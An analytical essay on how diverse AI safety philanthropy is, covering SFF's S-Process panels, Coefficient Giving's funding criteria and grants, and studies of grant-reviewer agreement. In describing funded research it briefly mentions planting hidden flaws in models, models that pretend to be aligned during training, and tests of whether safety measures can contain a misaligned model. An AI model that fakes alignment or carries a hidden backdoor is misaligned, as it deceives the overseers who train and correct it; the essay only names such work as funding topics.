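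A Speculator's SFF budget rises or falls depending on how highly recommenders later value the Speculator's grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, earns back $99,000 based on the recommenders' scores, and ends up with a budget of $249,000. If the Speculator is also a recommender, SFF leaves that person's scores out of the calculation to stop Speculators from rewarding themselves.

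This rule deals with self-interest, but the scheme can still make opinions more alike. Speculators can best increase their budgets by backing projects that recommenders will like. A Speculator and a recommender who have never met could therefore support the same work, and counting shared names would not reveal this overlap.

### What shared names can't establish

Someone who reviews for two funders may choose differently at each. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes taking part in four SFF rounds. The latest had more than 200 applications, and SFF's procedures required recommenders to engage with all of them. At Lightcone, Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside a few core interests. Mowshowitz might therefore support an unusual project at SFF but not consider it at Lightcone.

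Different reviewers may also hold similar opinions. A comparison of SFF's recommenders with Lightcone's evaluators counts Bourgon and Yudkowsky as separate people, but Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Bourgon runs. They may disagree about many grants, though probably less than two reviewers picked at random. Strangers can share a mistaken belief too, so Schmidt's board and Lightcone's evaluators may not be independent even though they have no members in common.

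Funders also have a good reason to use the same reviewers repeatedly, since few people know enough to judge this work. *Closing the LTFF*, written by an outgoing manager, argues that full-time grantmakers rarely develop a deep understanding of a field. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. Such people will often know the applicants. One reader of the announcement expected many grants to go to the grantmakers' friends and former colleagues, and thought this was acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

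New reviewers also take time to train. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40–50 hours of work at the start. Mowshowitz spent well over the suggested 30 hours on each round and still felt short of time, even though he already knew SFF's process and many of its applicants.

However, the pool of possible reviewers isn't tiny. SFF named six recommenders in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only three appeared on both lists. Some of the others may have served anonymously in the other year, but SFF still seems able to find new people. About 40 people also serve as Speculators, though some of them are recommenders too.

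Mowshowitz worries that new donors will give their money to cautious grantmaking organisations that make "correlated mistakes", and hopes Lightcone can help them avoid this. Lightcone could help if donors bring in evaluators from outside the existing network instead of deferring to the same few well-known ones.

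## Reading funders' criteria for the beliefs they share

Two funders with different donors and different reviewers will still make the same mistake if they share a wrong belief about AI. Funders seldom publish their beliefs, but many of the criteria they publish only make sense if certain things are true. For example, a funder would have little reason to pay for a tool that catches language models lying unless it expected language models, or something like them, to matter once AI becomes dangerous.

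We can find these beliefs by completing the sentence "this is useful only if..." for each kind of work a funder asks for. One of the favourite topics in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, is using a model's internals to estimate the chance of very rare misbehaviour. This is useful only if the people making the estimate can see those internals, and if dangerous models turn out to have internals like those of today's models. It also depends on a company changing its plans when it learns that its model has, say, a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible.

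The next step is to suppose each belief is false and estimate how much of the work's value would remain. If most of it would, the belief can be left out. Repeating this for other funders shows which beliefs recur. The beliefs have to be specific. Almost every AI safety funder thinks AI could be dangerous, but we can't tell from this whether their projects will fail together. It also helps to look for single events that would make several beliefs false at once.

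### Three sets of criteria

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months through its 2025 call for proposals on technical AI safety. It starred eight of the 21 research areas as favourites. Four involve attacking AI systems or making them more resistant to attack, for example by planting a hidden flaw in a model and checking whether standard safety training removes it. Two involve deception, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training. The other two use a model's internals for practical tasks, including the estimates of rare misbehaviour.

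Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the list. The first was that AI systems might be able to do most office work within a few years, so developers would need ways to control them. The second was that later systems might far exceed human ability, and many of the early methods would then fail because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people.

Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for new organisations. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which already have accident investigators, drug-trial regulators and independent auditors, and calls talented people the bottleneck. According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, each initiative on the project's list is endorsed by a grantmaker who has thought about the problem. An idea needs only one grantmaker's endorsement to get on the list, so there is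 room for unusual views. Grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million.

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, has very different priorities. Manifund lists several restrictions on AI that he favours: certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labels, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants constructive work, such as AI that assists human intelligence, safety specifications for AI systems, and controls built into computer hardware.

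The table applies the procedure to all three. "Yes" means that most of the work would lose most of its value if the belief were false, and "partly" means that some of it would. These are judgements, and the funders might disagree with some of them.

| Belief | 2025 technical call | Project Tailwind | Tallinn's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive within a few years | Partly | Partly | No |
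| Dangerous AI will resemble today's language models | Yes | Partly | No |
| Useful results will appear within about two years | Partly | No | No |
| AI companies will choose to act on the results | Yes | Partly | No |
| Governments will restrict AI and enforce the rules | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dangerous AI will need large data centres | No | No | Yes |
| Capable founders are scarcer than money | No | Yes | No |

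Much of the work doesn't depend on short timelines, though they look like the most obvious shared belief. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes decades to become useful, and gave three ways it could still help: AI might take many years to become dangerously capable, society might deliberately slow it down, or AI assistants might speed up the research. Only the last would help much if powerful AI arrives soon and nobody slows it down. Tallinn's priorities would be harder to achieve if timelines were very short, because governments would have little time to pass the laws.

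The 2025 call depends more on the belief that dangerous AI will resemble today's models. Researchers could start on any of the eight favourites by experimenting with existing models. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for new, more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. These three areas could have protected the portfolio if methods for today's models proved inadequate. Work in them could still be funded, and Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons for the high bar, such as the difficulty of telling a promising new approach from a bad one, but it made the portfolio more dependent on that one belief.

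Grant length favours work with early results, though less strictly. Open Philanthropy expected projects to last between six months and two years. It also offered general support to existing research institutes and money to start new ones, so a group with a ten-year plan could apply. That group would probably still need to show some progress when it asked for a renewal.

The two beliefs about who will act are easy to confuse because all three funders need somebody to use the work they pay for. But a method for detecting deception is most useful if companies want it, whereas a liability law can work on companies that don't want it. If AI companies became less cooperative, the first kind of work would lose value and the second might gain some. Tallinn's approach depends on whether anyone can make the companies comply, and one critic considered veto committees unworkable until outsiders have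 real power over AI companies.

Tallinn's priorities therefore look fairly independent of Coefficient's technical call, but mostly because they are about policy. Data-centre certificates, for example, can't count as a second agenda in a portfolio of technical alignment research. Only a few items on Tallinn's list, such as safety specifications, would belong in that portfolio.

Different beliefs could also turn out to be wrong for the same reason. If a company discovered a new kind of AI that learns from little data and runs on a few ordinary computers, tools for reading today's language models might not work on it, and inspectors at large data centres would never see it. Coefficient and Tallinn could then both lose much of the value of the work they funded, even though no row of the table has a "yes" for both.

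### Comparing the criteria with actual grants

Published criteria are only a rough guide to where money goes. Before its main 2026 round, SFF estimated that its Freedom Track would receive $2–4 million. According to Manifund, it received $31.2 million and became the largest of the three tracks. Judging SFF's portfolio by its plans would have given far too little weight to the beliefs of the Freedom Track's recommenders.

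*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) made this kind of comparison for Open Philanthropy. It sorted the non-policy AI grants in the funder's public database by topic. The database listed $28 million for 2024, and 68% of it, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. The other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and everything else. Spending on these other topics had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and looked likely to total $10.8 million in 2024.

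The analysis took a few hours, classified most grants by their names alone, and by its own account contains errors. A bigger problem is that the database was incomplete. Open Philanthropy later put its technical safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million. The true share for evaluations was therefore between 38%, if none of the missing $22 million went to them, and 82%, if all of it did.

Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for benchmarks of language models, so the 68% may reflect a single decision more than a lasting preference. That decision still depended on the belief that somebody will act when a test has an alarming result. According to the analysis, this is doubtful, and evaluations could give people an excellent understanding of dangerous AI without preventing anyone from building it. A commenter elsewhere attributed Open Philanthropy's interest in evaluations to too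 much trust in AI companies, and thought its leaders had also steered many talented people towards them.

Evaluations remained a priority in 2025. Open Philanthropy opened a separate call to improve tests of AI capabilities, arguing that the tests were not on track to do what people expected of them. One of its concerns was that outside testers already had too little access to models. But the rest of the technical portfolio grew much faster. Coefficient's technical team made more than $140 million of grants in 2025, and three of its 2026 grants total about $240 million. Those three grants went to Resolution, Redwood, and an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

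The 68% figure is probably out of date. If that share still held in 2026, Coefficient would have to spend about $510 million on evaluations to balance those three grants. That is about half of the $1 billion or more it expects to commit to AI safety that year, which also has to pay for security work and training people. Some people might call Redwood's work evaluation, because it tests whether safety measures can contain a misaligned model. Even if its whole grant counted, evaluations would need to receive about $360 million in total.

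The newer grants also rest on a wider range of beliefs than the 2025 call. A general mathematical result about learning systems might still apply if AI developers abandoned today's designs, while a theory built around current models might not. But the newer grants are also larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, and it approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. A mistaken belief behind one $160 million grant can do as much damage as the same mistake behind 160 grants of $1 million, and with fewer grantees, fewer people might notice it.

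### What Coefficient will not fund

A funder can also narrow its portfolio by refusing certain kinds of people or organisations, and its calls for proposals may not reveal this. In 2024 Oliver Habryka of Lightcone argued that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of the people who created the field of AI safety. Habryka listed MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone itself among the organisations that could no longer get its money. Habryka attributed this to concern about reputation, and said that to get a grant, people had to avoid controversial statements and anything that might embarrass Moskovitz.

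Habryka believed that the funder had ruled out people because of their associations, however good their other work was. If he was right, this would affect several alignment agendas at once, because an interpretability researcher and a theorist from the same unpopular group would both be turned away.

Habryka admitted that the account relied on guesses and second-hand reports, and later added Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, as a probable exception. Two other organisations, ARC and METR, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money by choice because of conflicts of interest. Habryka also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood could no longer get funding. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, so either the guess was wrong or the policy changed. Moskovitz has also agreed to put money into Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

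One reader thought a simpler explanation than blacklisting was that Open Philanthropy made few technical grants to anyone. It had only two technical grantmakers, and there might not be many exciting projects outside the AI companies. Habryka agreed that its technical grantmaking had been limited, but said it was still by far the largest funder and also paid for a lot of policy and training. Someone else added that much of its technical money went to academics outside the usual AI safety community, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it funds only its friends.

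Favaloro reported that staff had found few excellent projects ready to start, but also said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending. Later events fit the staff shortage better. After the funder hired more people and published its 2025 call, technical grants rose from about $50 million a year to more than $140 million. The field was growing too, so some of the new projects may not have existed in 2024. But staff had probably found few projects earlier in part because too few people were looking.

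The argument about politics concerned policy work, not technical research. Habryka had heard that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund any policy work even slightly to the right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy team, replied that this was far from true. Good Ventures had said that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. Muehlhauser's team had searched for years and found few groups that were good enough.

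Habryka wasn't satisfied, and estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. On that estimate, a group that Good Ventures disliked had lost its best chance of funding, whatever the staff thought of it. Muehlhauser said that the 95% figure was wrong, including for the policy team. Habryka also suspected that Muehlhauser's team had missed people in its years of searching, because many who could do good conservative policy work were outside the circles it knew.

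Both accounts could be partly true. If a funder has a reputation for rejecting certain people, those people will stop applying, and its staff will honestly report that they see few good applications. Grant totals can't distinguish between the two accounts, but one could ask people who never applied why they didn't, or check whether projects that Coefficient turned down went on to do well with other funders' money.

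When Coefficient Giving recruits founders to fill gaps, it reshapes each project around the founder's strengths and strategic views. How much this diversifies the field's bets will depend on how much the founders change the projects. If Coefficient picks the gap, the founder and the budget, a dozen new organisations could start from the same idea of what the field lacks. Coefficient is at least open to founders from a range of backgrounds, from machine learning and auditing to running events.

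### Whose tastes does research follow?

Even if every funder's grants rest on the same belief, the funders may not be the cause. Researchers might prefer that kind of work anyway, or the evidence might have persuaded everybody. If funders' preferences drive the research, funding for a research direction should usually come before the papers. If researchers' preferences drive it, the papers should come first. If people are following the evidence, they should change direction after an important result, including people who don't need grants.

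In a history of the field that collects 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, funding and papers rarely came at the same time. Interpretability papers came long before the grants, while governance funding came before the publications. Philosophy and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events before 2014 to 6% since 2024, and technical safety rose to about 60%. The 67% is weak evidence because it is based on only nine events.

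Its most striking result is that interpretability attracts about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. But the grant data have large gaps, so this is weak evidence that funders have had little to do with the subject's popularity. For example, the history records only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, whereas the 2024 analysis found about $19 million in a single year. Companies also pay for a lot of interpretability research without making grants. And interpretability may not be unusually popular, since interpretability papers increased about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, while AI safety papers as a whole increased nearly 11-fold.

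The decline of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, is also puzzling. Activity fell after 2021, and in 2024 MIRI, which had started the subject, moved from technical research to communications and policy. The history suggests that donors lost interest in abstract theory once experiments on language models became possible. But it also found that agent foundations had more money than its number of papers would predict, which is odd if a lack of money caused the decline. The mismatch may be partly because the history counts papers by keyword, and older work often didn't use the term "agent foundations".

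Companies, not philanthropists, probably drove the growth of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The number of papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The technique began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make commercial chatbots useful. Its success in products was the evidence that mattered, but that success doesn't show that it will keep a much more capable AI safe.

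Interpretability is a better test, because a team that didn't depend on grants changed its mind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. The team had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into understandable parts.

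Open Philanthropy had reached a similar view by early 2025. It noted that interpretability had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals, asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, and starred practical applications as a favourite. A funder and a company team with its own budget agreed that the older approach had disappointed, and both could cite results. Their agreement looks more like a response to evidence than a funder imposing its taste, but each already knew something of the other's thinking. Max Nadeau, a program officer on Coefficient's technical team, used to do interpretability research, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

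Trainees' projects could provide another test. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg gathered the public project lists of MATS and three similar programmes (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each project by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Mentors choose most of the projects, so the lists reflect researchers' tastes more closely than a funder's call does.

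They aren't fully independent of funders, though. MATS has received grants from Coefficient, and Coefficient's technical grantmakers mentor some MATS fellows. A mentor who hopes for a grant next year also has a reason to offer projects that a funder will like. Dividing the projects by who pays the mentor would be more informative. If mentors at AI companies, universities and Coefficient's grantees all offered about the same mix of projects, Coefficient's money probably wouldn't explain that mix. If only its grantees favoured the areas starred in its call, its influence would be much harder to dismiss.

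## Comparing what separate panels chose from the same applications

Showing different judges the same applications is another way to find out how much a portfolio depends on them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allows this comparison because each of its three panels can evaluate every eligible application, and SFF publishes what each one recommended. Alongside its Main Track, SFF runs a Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, and a Fairness Track, which looks for ways AI could help disadvantaged people. About $29 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025 was for AI, including a lot of policy work, so the comparison covers much more than technical alignment research.

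### How the S-Process works

SFF's panels use the S-Process, in which each recommender draws a curve for each project instead of voting on it. The curve shows how much good an extra dollar would do, given how much the project already has. For a small theory group, the first $100,000 might be very valuable because it pays for a researcher, the next $100,000 half as valuable, and anything over $500,000 useless.

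The curves don't always match what the recommenders think. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 recommenders, describes an experienced colleague whose curves fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. The colleague changed some of them after the critic disagreed. Another recommender, who may have been that colleague, replied that the original curves made more sense in context.

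The recommenders then discuss the projects and revise their curves, and they can read each other's notes and ask questions. Meanwhile, the donor draws a curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct more money. The software simulates how each recommender would allocate different budgets, so the donor can compare the results. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes this as a competition to convince the donor. Recommenders don't learn their budgets until the end.

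Finally, the software takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving some of one recommender's budget to the project where it would do the most good according to that recommender's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In one 2021 round, it allocated $1,000 per turn.

This can hide agreement. Suppose Anna and Ben have $200,000 each, the software moves $100,000 per turn, and both like the same interpretability lab best, which can use $200,000. Anna scores the lab's first $100,000 at 10 and its second at 6, and scores every other project at 5 or less. Ben scores the lab at 9 and then 5, and a verification project at 7 and then 4. Anna goes first and gives the lab $100,000. Ben scores the lab's remaining $100,000 at only 5, so Ben's first $100,000 goes to the verification project instead. Anna then funds the rest of the lab's budget. The published figures would show the lab receiving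 $200,000 from Anna and nothing from Ben, although it was Ben's favourite too.

When recommenders take turns allocating $1,000, it hardly matters who goes first, but the one who is keener on a project can still end up funding most of it. So although the three panels review applications at the same time, what each recommender funds depends on what the others have already funded. SFF published its description of turn-taking before it added the Freedom and Fairness panels, so this assumes the software still worked that way in 2025.

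In 2023, Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both SFF and a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed decided on its grants first, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding people who had applied to both.

A project needs only one enthusiastic recommender to get funded, so the S-Process could neglect projects that many recommenders like a little. To counter this, SFF adds a simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. SFF allocated $3.6 million through it in 2025. FAR.AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 total this way, and no panel gave it more than $170,000.

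The donor can make final adjustments before SFF announces the results. SFF doesn't publish these adjustments separately, so some of the differences between panels may come from the donor. Donors can also make grants that the S-Process didn't recommend.

### Similar choices, very different amounts

SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025. The Main panel contributed to 60 of them, the Freedom panel to 71 and the Fairness panel to 21. Main and Freedom both contributed to 46, and all three panels to nine.

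Two panels that fund so many projects would share many of them by chance. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises SFF's rounds, said in a reply to the 2026 critique that there were about 120 proposals in 2025. If Main had chosen 60 of those at random and Freedom had chosen 71, we would expect them to share 60 × 71 ÷ 120, or about 36. They shared 46, so they agreed more than chance would predict but were far from unanimous.

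The panels agreed less about amounts. One measure of overlap adds up the smaller of two panels' budget shares for each project. Identical portfolios would overlap by 100%, and portfolios with no projects in common by 0%. Main and Freedom overlapped by 32%, Main and Fairness by 10%, and Freedom and Fairness by 7%. Yet Main and Freedom each gave about 80% of their money to projects that the other also supported. In 16 of the 46 shared projects, one panel gave roughly ten times as much as the other, or more.

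The table shows some of the research groups and one individual theorist. PIBBSS brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, ACS studies alignment in complex systems, METR tests what AI models can do, and Timaeus studies how models develop during training. The Eisenstat Research Program is the theorist's work.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
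| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| ACS | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

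If Main had been the only panel and had given the same amount, PIBBSS would have received $12,000, which wouldn't pay one researcher for a year. A count of shared grants would still include PIBBSS as a point of agreement between the Main and Freedom panels.

MIRI is a less convincing example. Two of the Main panel's six recommenders worked there, and in 2021 SFF didn't let recommenders fund groups where they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, only four people on the Main panel could have supported MIRI. MIRI had also moved from technical research to communications and policy by the time the panels chose, so they may have disagreed about its policy work.

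Both large grants were mostly matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipient raised an equal amount elsewhere. These pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's total and $994,000 of PIBBSS's. The software gave a boost to projects that accepted such pledges, because the money would attract other donations. The Freedom panel may therefore have been less enthusiastic about the two groups than the amounts suggest.

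The panel had not always favoured them. Two of its three members in 2025, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, had also served in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That year the panel recommended $54,000 for MIRI and nothing for PIBBSS, while the Main panel recommended $49,000 for PIBBSS. The large grants in 2025 may reflect a new member, a stronger application or the matching pledges more than any lasting difference between the panels.

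Main and Freedom were much closer on some kinds of theory. Seven grants went to people and small groups working on agent foundations or similar theory: one each to Wentworth, the Eisenstat program, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, David Lorell and James Payor, and two to the Agent Foundations Field Network. The Main panel gave the seven $634,000, the Freedom panel gave $691,000 and the Fairness panel gave nothing. Replacing Main with Freedom would have changed little for this kind of work, but replacing either with Fairness would have removed its funding.

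### Why the overlap is hard to interpret

SFF doesn't list the applications it rejected. The estimate of 120 proposals allows a rough comparison with chance, but the panels may have disagreed more about some kinds of rejected work than others. If every panel rejected every unusual verification project, for example, the published table wouldn't show it.

A zero in the table doesn't always mean the panel disliked the project. In 2026, SFF asked recommenders to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and Ashkie said the required workload was otherwise the same in 2025. Recommenders also divided the proposals among themselves. The Fairness panel had only three members, so it may not have looked closely at some theory projects. The critic doesn't recall reading any application in full and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. If several recommenders used the same bad summary,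 they could all make the same mistake.

Discussion probably made the panels look more alike, while turn-taking made them look less alike. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so the 32% overlap could overstate or understate how much the panels' judgements agreed.

SFF also publishes amounts for whole panels, not for individual members, so most of the Freedom panel's money for MIRI could have come from one person. Two members of the same panel might also have disagreed as much as the panels did.

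The recommenders' original curves would help with most of these problems, because they cover projects that got nothing and were drawn before the software's turn-taking began. Comparing the first curves with the final ones would show how much recommenders changed their minds after talking. Someone assessing a portfolio could ask recommenders for their curves, which SFF lets them share if they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of colleagues who want to stay anonymous.

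### The 2026 round

SFF's 2026 round had two donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. That was more than twice the top of SFF's $14–28 million estimate, but SFF often exceeds its estimates. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023 after estimating $10 million.

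The change in who directed the money was more unusual:

| Panel | 2025 ($ million) | Estimate for 2026 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |

The Freedom panel's three members directed almost half the money, an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million each for the Main panel's six members. There were twelve recommenders in both 2025 and 2026, but the effective number fell from 9.6 to 8.4. This calculation gives everyone on a panel equal influence and divides the Synthetic Mean's money equally among all twelve, so the true numbers are probably lower.

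The donors' curves for each recommender affect these amounts, so the donors presumably found the Freedom panel more convincing than SFF had expected. At least $2.2 million of the $14.0 million that the panel directed in 2025 must have gone to projects that weren't about freedom, because applications that mentioned freedom received only $11.8 million from all the panels together.

There was also a dispute about who could block a grant. SFC can refuse to carry out a grant, even one that recommenders support, if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In September 2026, Ashkie admitted that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined some grants that recommenders supported. It doesn't want to fund work it expects to inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating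 violence.

Before deciding on the disputed proposals, SFC consulted its advisory panel of outside organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC makes the decision, although early messages to recommenders wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants. SFC usually tells recommenders how many organisations were for and against a grant, but keeps each organisation's answer private.

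The panel might catch dangers that individual recommenders miss, but it isn't very independent of SFF. SFC invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before. SFC can also raise the same objection to proposals from every track. If SFC wrongly decided that a type of project was harmful, adding a fourth panel of recommenders wouldn't get that type of project through SFF.

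The donors can also change their minds after SFF announces a grant, even if several panels supported the work. On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth, whose work the Main and Freedom panels had both supported in 2025. Its stated reason was public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", not the quality of the research. Wentworth had already received an earlier grant, but the donors would not pay the rest.

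### Can varied panels diversify one donor's money?

A donor could get more varied grants from several panels than from one committee that has to agree. In 2025, 33 of SFF's 88 grants had support from only one of the three panels. A majority vote of the panels would have rejected those 33. They got funding because the S-Process doesn't require a majority, and the donor didn't have to decide in advance which panel was right.

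However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose the panels to represent different political values. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) argues that a group that needs agreement from both left and right may neglect values that one side tends to champion. SFF recruits reviewers who care about each value. But two reviewers can disagree about freedom and still both believe that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models. If that belief is wrong, their technical grants could fail together.

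For technical alignment research, it would probably be more useful to choose panels with different beliefs about AI. One panel could expect today's methods to work on much more capable systems, and another could expect them to fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already tries to include different perspectives. According to its 2026 guidance, recommenders change every round, so rejected applicants will probably face new people if they reapply.

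The donor still has much influence over the result. In 2021, Tallinn chose the candidates for recommender, though partly at random, and donors decide how much to trust each recommender. Recommenders who want a larger budget therefore have a reason to choose projects the donor will like. Mowshowitz thinks SFF is unusually good at getting people to cooperate instead of gaming the system, which may limit this problem. Donors also don't seem to want only recommendations that fit their plans. If they did, the Freedom panel would probably have stayed closer to its estimate.

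Matching pledges, which made up $9.7 million (28%) of SFF's recommendations in 2025, bring in some outside judgement. FAR.AI chose a pledge that pays $1 for every $4 it raises elsewhere, so it needs almost $2.9 million from other donors to collect the full $719,000. If those donors are sceptical, Tallinn keeps most of the money. But if they give because SFF recommended FAR.AI, they add little independent judgement.

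SFF could make its panels more independent by having each one finish its curves before seeing the others' notes. The software could still allocate money in turns afterwards, so that nobody paid for the same work twice. But recommenders would lose a chance to correct each other. Many of them have never done the job before, and the critic found that they often lacked information that professional grantmakers have. SFF could give every panel the same basic facts about each applicant, such as how long its savings will last, and let the panels discuss their opinions only after recording their first curves.

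## How far reviewers of the same proposal agree

SFF's panels chose different projects partly because SFF recruited them for different values. Panels with the same values would also differ, because reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Science funders have studied this disagreement for decades, and their results give a rough idea of how much an alignment project's funding depends on which reviewers assess it.

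The usual measure is inter-rater reliability, which is how far different reviewers give the same proposal the same score. In this invented example, two reviewers score six proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best:

| Proposal | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The two reviewers differ by 2 points on every proposal, which gives their scores for each proposal a variance of 2.0. The six proposals' average scores have a variance of 5.6. Disagreement accounts for 1.0 of that (2.0 divided by two reviewers), and the other 4.6 comes from differences between proposals that both reviewers recognize. The reliability is therefore 4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 2.0), or about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 70% of the variation in scores comes from the proposals and 30%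 from the reviewers' disagreements.

Averaging more reviewers' scores improves reliability. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). When r is 0.25, averaging four reviewers gives a reliability of 0.57, and averaging nine gives 0.75. Reliability doesn't measure accuracy, since reviewers who share a mistaken belief can agree perfectly.

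### Agreement before and after discussion

In a study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. They found no agreement on the applications' quality, one of the lowest results on record. The estimated reliability was 0, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.14. An application's result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

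NIH reviewers normally meet after scoring applications alone. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) recreated these meetings with 42 experienced reviewers in four panels. Three members of a panel read each application in advance, and the panel then discussed the half with the better scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the three readers averaged 0.09 before discussion and 0.55 afterwards. Including the rest of the panel raised it to 0.67, but NIH expects those members to score within the readers' range or announce that they haven't. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 before discussion to −0.05 afterwards.

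For example, the four panels' readers gave one application average scores between 2.0 and 3.7 on NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst. After discussion, three panels gave it 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. The fourth had ranked it too low to discuss.

Recordings of the meetings suggest that panels disagreed partly because each worked out for itself what the scores meant. In one panel, all three readers gave an application a 4. After the chair remarked that this was a very good score for work with such serious problems, all three changed to 5, a worse score. Readers in another panel settled on 3 for the same application.

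Some of the difference between panels is harmless. The panel that changed its scores to 5 was harsher than the others on average, but a panel that is equally harsh on everything will still favour the same applications. The evidence that discussion drives panels apart is also weak, because only 12 applications came up in more than one panel and the change narrowly missed statistical significance. In a Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues mention, two randomly chosen panels assessed the same 65 applications, and discussion merely failed to improve reliability.

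Six recommenders who agree after talking to each other probably give a donor less evidence than six who agreed before talking.

### How often would other reviewers change the result?

Few funders pay two panels to judge the same applications. Graves and colleagues (2011) used a simulation to estimate what would happen if they did. According to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, they used data on 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, scored by 45 panels of 7 to 13 members. They repeatedly redrew the scores at random, so that some reviewers' scores could count twice and others not at all, and checked which proposals still won funding.

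*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that 59% of the 620 funded proposals lost at least once in repeated draws of the original panels' scores. Only 9% of all 2,705 proposals won every time. The 59% counts a proposal that lost in one draw out of a hundred the same as one that lost in fifty, so it isn't the share of the money that would have gone to other people. The method could also understate the role of luck, because it never brought in a new group of reviewers.

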